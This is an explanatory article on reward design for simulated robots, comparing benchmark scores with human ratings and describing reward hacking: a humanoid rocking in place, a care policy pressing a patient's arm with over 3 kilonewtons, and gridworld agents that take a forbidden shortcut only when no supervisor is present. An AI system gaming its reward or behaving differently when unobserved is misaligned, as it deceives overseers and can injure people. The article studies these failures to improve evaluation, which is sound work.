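In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reported a small study of how well scores match human judgement. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips of policies trained on automatically written rewards. They rated completion (whether the policy achieved the task) on a five-point scale and, for all but the MuJoCo tasks, also rated naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). The table compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both rescaled from 0 to 1.

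| Benchmark | Clips | Mean score | Mean completion rating | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The native score can be right even when it correlates poorly with the raters' judgements. On the Assistax care tasks, the raters scored the behaviour higher than the benchmark did. They could see the robot arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but the video often did not show whether the tool touched its target. The simulator measures contact directly, so the native score is probably the better guide on these tasks.

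On HumanoidBench, the raters scored the clips much lower than the benchmark did, with an average of 0.10 compared with 0.33. The benchmark rewards staying in the right posture and moving forward, but the raters did not regard most of the resulting movement as walking or crawling. They gave nearly every clip a low rating, so their ratings varied too little to correlate strongly with any score. The difference between the averages is therefore more informative than the correlation.

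Both raters were authors of the paper and knew the study's purpose, but they did not know which method had produced each clip. Most clips had only one rater. On the clips that both rated, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion (24 clips) and 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips). They were also less consistent about naturalness when they unknowingly saw a clip again, repeating their rating 62% of the time, compared with 84% for completion. On HumanoidBench, however, the raters marked all 73 of their naturalness ratings as high-confidence, and 70 of those were the lowest possible.

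### Hopping backwards and rocking in place

The study scored each HumanoidBench clip by its reward as a share of 700, the return that counts as success. Of the 67 learned policies, 9 scored above 75%, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Some flailed as they moved. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, so the proportion doesn't show how often such policies occur.

These movements might have been an accident of training, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. These movements therefore score well under this reward whatever algorithm a designer uses.

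Rocking in place can earn a reward for speed if moving backwards isn't penalised. In the standard MuJoCo rewards, moving backwards cancels the points for moving forward. HumanoidBench instead multiplies a speed factor by factors for posture and effort. If the speed factor stays between 0 and 1, as factors in such products usually do, moving backwards adds no reward but isn't penalised. A robot could move forward at the target speed of 1 metre per second for 80% of the time, then jerk back at 4 metres per second for the other 20%, and end up where it started with about 80% of the reward for speed.

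The same study's benchmark score for walking was average forward speed over the whole run. This score would reveal the rocking but not the backward hopping, because a robot can travel in the right direction while facing the wrong way.

An earlier and larger study also found that controllers with similar scores can move very differently. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compared two controllers for a simulated humanoid, TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer. TD-MPC2 learned each task from the reward alone, which was mostly proportional to forward speed. Puppeteer first learned to imitate recorded human movement. The two earned similar returns on seven of eight tasks. The researchers showed 46 students pairs of clips about ten seconds long, and 96% of responses rated Puppeteer as more natural, while the other 4% rated the two as equally natural. On the eighth task,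 climbing stairs, TD-MPC2 earned the higher return by rolling up the stairs.

### Three kilonewtons on a patient's arm

The most worrying policy in the 2026 study came from a simulated care task in *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025). In this task, a robot is meant to scratch an itch on a person's arm with a force of 3 newtons while moving at 0.1 metres per second. The policy scored well on the task's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, over a thousand times the intended force. This is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

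Adding up rewards can hide a failure like this. A run lasts 1,000 steps, so if the reward for a step cannot fall below zero, ten steps of crushing the arm reduce the total by at most about 1% of its maximum. Assistax uses rigid shapes to keep the simulation fast, so the peak might be lower on a real arm, which is soft, but even a much lower peak could injure someone.

The task designers had anticipated part of the problem. *Assistive Gym* (2019), the benchmark that inspired Assistax, adds a reward for respecting the person's preferences to the task reward. One of its terms penalises force applied away from the place that needs help. Assistax has an optional preference reward for keeping force and speed within certain ranges and not repeatedly breaking contact. This reward makes up 40% to 50% of the maximum reward per step. The policy that crushed the arm scored badly on the preference reward.

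But a preference reward is still a sum, so it can also hide a brief peak in force if the rest of the run is gentle. A designer who cares about injury should report the largest force in each run separately.

### Four outcomes and what to fix

A designer who records both the surrogate return and the native score will see one of four results. In the table, "high" means at least as high as the intended behaviour would earn.

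| Surrogate return | Native score | Likely explanation | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The controller works, or both rewards miss the same fault | Nothing if the behaviour is right; otherwise the native reward, then the surrogate |
| High | Low | The surrogate pays for the wrong behaviour | The surrogate, once the designer has confirmed that the native score is right |
| Low | High | The surrogate undervalues good behaviour, or the native reward has a loophole | The surrogate if the behaviour is right; otherwise the native reward |
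| Low | Low | The controller has not learned the task | The algorithm, its settings, the training time or the guidance in the surrogate |

High scores on both the surrogate and native rewards are the easiest result to misread, because both suggest success. In CoastRunners, a single score served as both rewards. A score well above what competent people achieve is a reason to watch the controller's behaviour before calling it a success.

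The second result usually suggests a problem with the surrogate, as with the car that stopped on the ramp. But the native reward can also be disputed, as it was for the pandemic controller.

The third case would occur if the surrogate rewarded contact with both hands and a humanoid threw its package to the target, as Eureka's humanoid sometimes did. The surrogate would then be closer than the native reward to what the designer wants.

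*HumanoidBench* (2024) describes an example of the fourth. In a hurdle task, the robot learned to run at the expected speed but not to jump. It adopted poses that let it hit the hurdle without falling, so the episode continued, and it stopped exploring. Jumping would have earned more reward, so the failure came from the learner.

The designer can look for faults in the native reward before training, using the same sanity checks as for surrogates. An easy way to apply them is to write a deliberately silly policy, like the one that rocks in place.

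### Measuring force, energy and posture

When the designer can name what a score leaves out, the simplest remedy is to measure it, and the measure can be basic. On a hurdles task, the average torso height was 96 centimetres for Puppeteer and 86 for TD-MPC2, so this one number separated the two styles of movement.

Some recent work makes these measures part of training. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) trains a simulated Booster T1 humanoid to follow commands and to yield to outside forces. The policy takes the weights of the two goals as input, so the designer can change them without retraining. *PCHC* (2026) does the same with energy use and resistance to disturbances on the Unitree G1. It compares five settings, from all the weight on saving energy to all of it on resisting disturbances, and changes the weights while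 the robot is moving.

This lets the designer see the trade-off before choosing, but it doesn't help with anything outside the listed goals. For example, a policy that saves energy and yields to a push could still be noisy.

Tests on hardware can reveal faults that a simulator does not model. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) developed a low-cost set of repeatable tests and used it on Digit, a humanoid robot. The tests measure how well a controller follows commands, recovers from disturbances and saves energy. Reporting these separately showed trade-offs between controllers and areas where a reward needed improvement. *FastTD3* similarly warns that the usual measure, the return over a run, may not capture how useful a policy is in practice. A designer should still check for dangerous forces in simulation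 first, because a robot that scratches a patient with 3 kilonewtons of force could cause serious injury.

### Asking people to judge

People can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model writes rewards and people choose between videos of the resulting policies. When the task was to make a humanoid jump, some policies lifted one leg and then pushed off with the other, which got the robot off the ground but did not look like a human jump. A volunteer rejected this behaviour and chose less successful attempts with more promising movement. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping.

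OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. That seems likely, because anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing. Human feedback is less useful when the video doesn't show the fault. The raters could not see contact force, and in the 2026 study some camera angles hid the outcome so badly that the researchers had to re-render the clips. Raters therefore need the relevant measurements beside the video, and so does any AI model that judges in their place.

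### Hidden performance functions

Another remedy is to keep a second score that is not used in training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small environments in which the agent receives a reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers wanted.

One environment recreates the boat race. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and the hidden function measures its progress around the track over 100 steps. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much reward as racing, so the reward gives the agent no reason to complete laps. In another environment, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, but the hidden function also subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if the box ends up in a corner, where the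 agent cannot move it back.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. In these two environments and two others, the algorithms earned high rewards but scored poorly on the hidden function. In one of the other two, a shortcut costs 30 points only if a supervisor is present. The agents learned to take it when the supervisor was absent, so a test under supervision would not have revealed the problem.

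Leike and colleagues defend judging an agent by a score it never receives, which may seem unfair. They argue that designers of real systems will often face this situation, and that they want agents to follow the spirit of an objective rather than its exact wording. The objection matters less when the aim is to test the reward, because a poor hidden score is evidence that the reward is incomplete, whether or not the agent could have inferred what was missing.

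Someone still has to write the hidden function, and it can have gaps too. In the gridworlds, the designers knew what they had left out of the reward. For a care robot, a designer might record peak force but not use it to train or choose the policy. Like any held-out test, this works only until the designer starts tuning to it. Leike and colleagues add that such tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove there is none.

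### When odd movement is acceptable

A low naturalness rating means only that the robot didn't move as the rater expected. A robot's motors, joints and weight differ from a person's, so its best gait may not look human. If the designer asked only for a robot that gets up the stairs, a robot that rolls up them has succeeded.

Whether odd movement matters depends on its consequences. A robot that rolls up stairs cannot carry a tray, and one that hops backwards may not see where it is going. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) notes that an unnatural gait can intimidate people, make annoying noise and wear out parts of the feet faster. It proposes a method for comparing the joint movements and forces of humans and humanoids, and applies it at 28 walking speeds. The method can locate differences, but the designer still has to decide whether they do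 any harm.

If a strange gait is safe, quiet and efficient, the designer can keep it. Otherwise, the designer should change the native score to penalise the specific harm the gait causes. A general penalty for looking unnatural would be a poor substitute, because the two raters disagreed so much about naturalness outside HumanoidBench.

### Changing a benchmark's reward

Correcting a native reward makes old scores hard to compare with new ones, especially if nobody records the change. Meta-World provides a training reward for each robot-arm task and scores policies by their success rate. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) reports that the maintainers at some point replaced the original training rewards, V1, with a new set, V2, without documenting it. For success on a pick-and-place task, V1 gave about 1,200 points per step, while V2 gives 10.

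Later papers compared results from both versions as if they were equivalent. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for three methods that each train one policy on ten tasks. The first column comes from an earlier publication, and the other two from new runs by McLean and colleagues.

| Method | Published | V1 rewards | V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
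| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Soft Modularization came last in the published comparison, but its published score matches its V1 result, while the scores of the other two methods are closer to their V2 results. When all three methods trained on V2, Soft Modularization came first by a small margin.

The 2025 release keeps both sets of rewards as named options, so researchers can state which one they used. V2 made the tasks easier to learn, but better training rewards do not change what counts as success. In the 2026 comparison of reward-design methods, a Meta-World run succeeded if the success signal came on for at least one step, so a robot that put an object in place and then knocked it away would still have passed.
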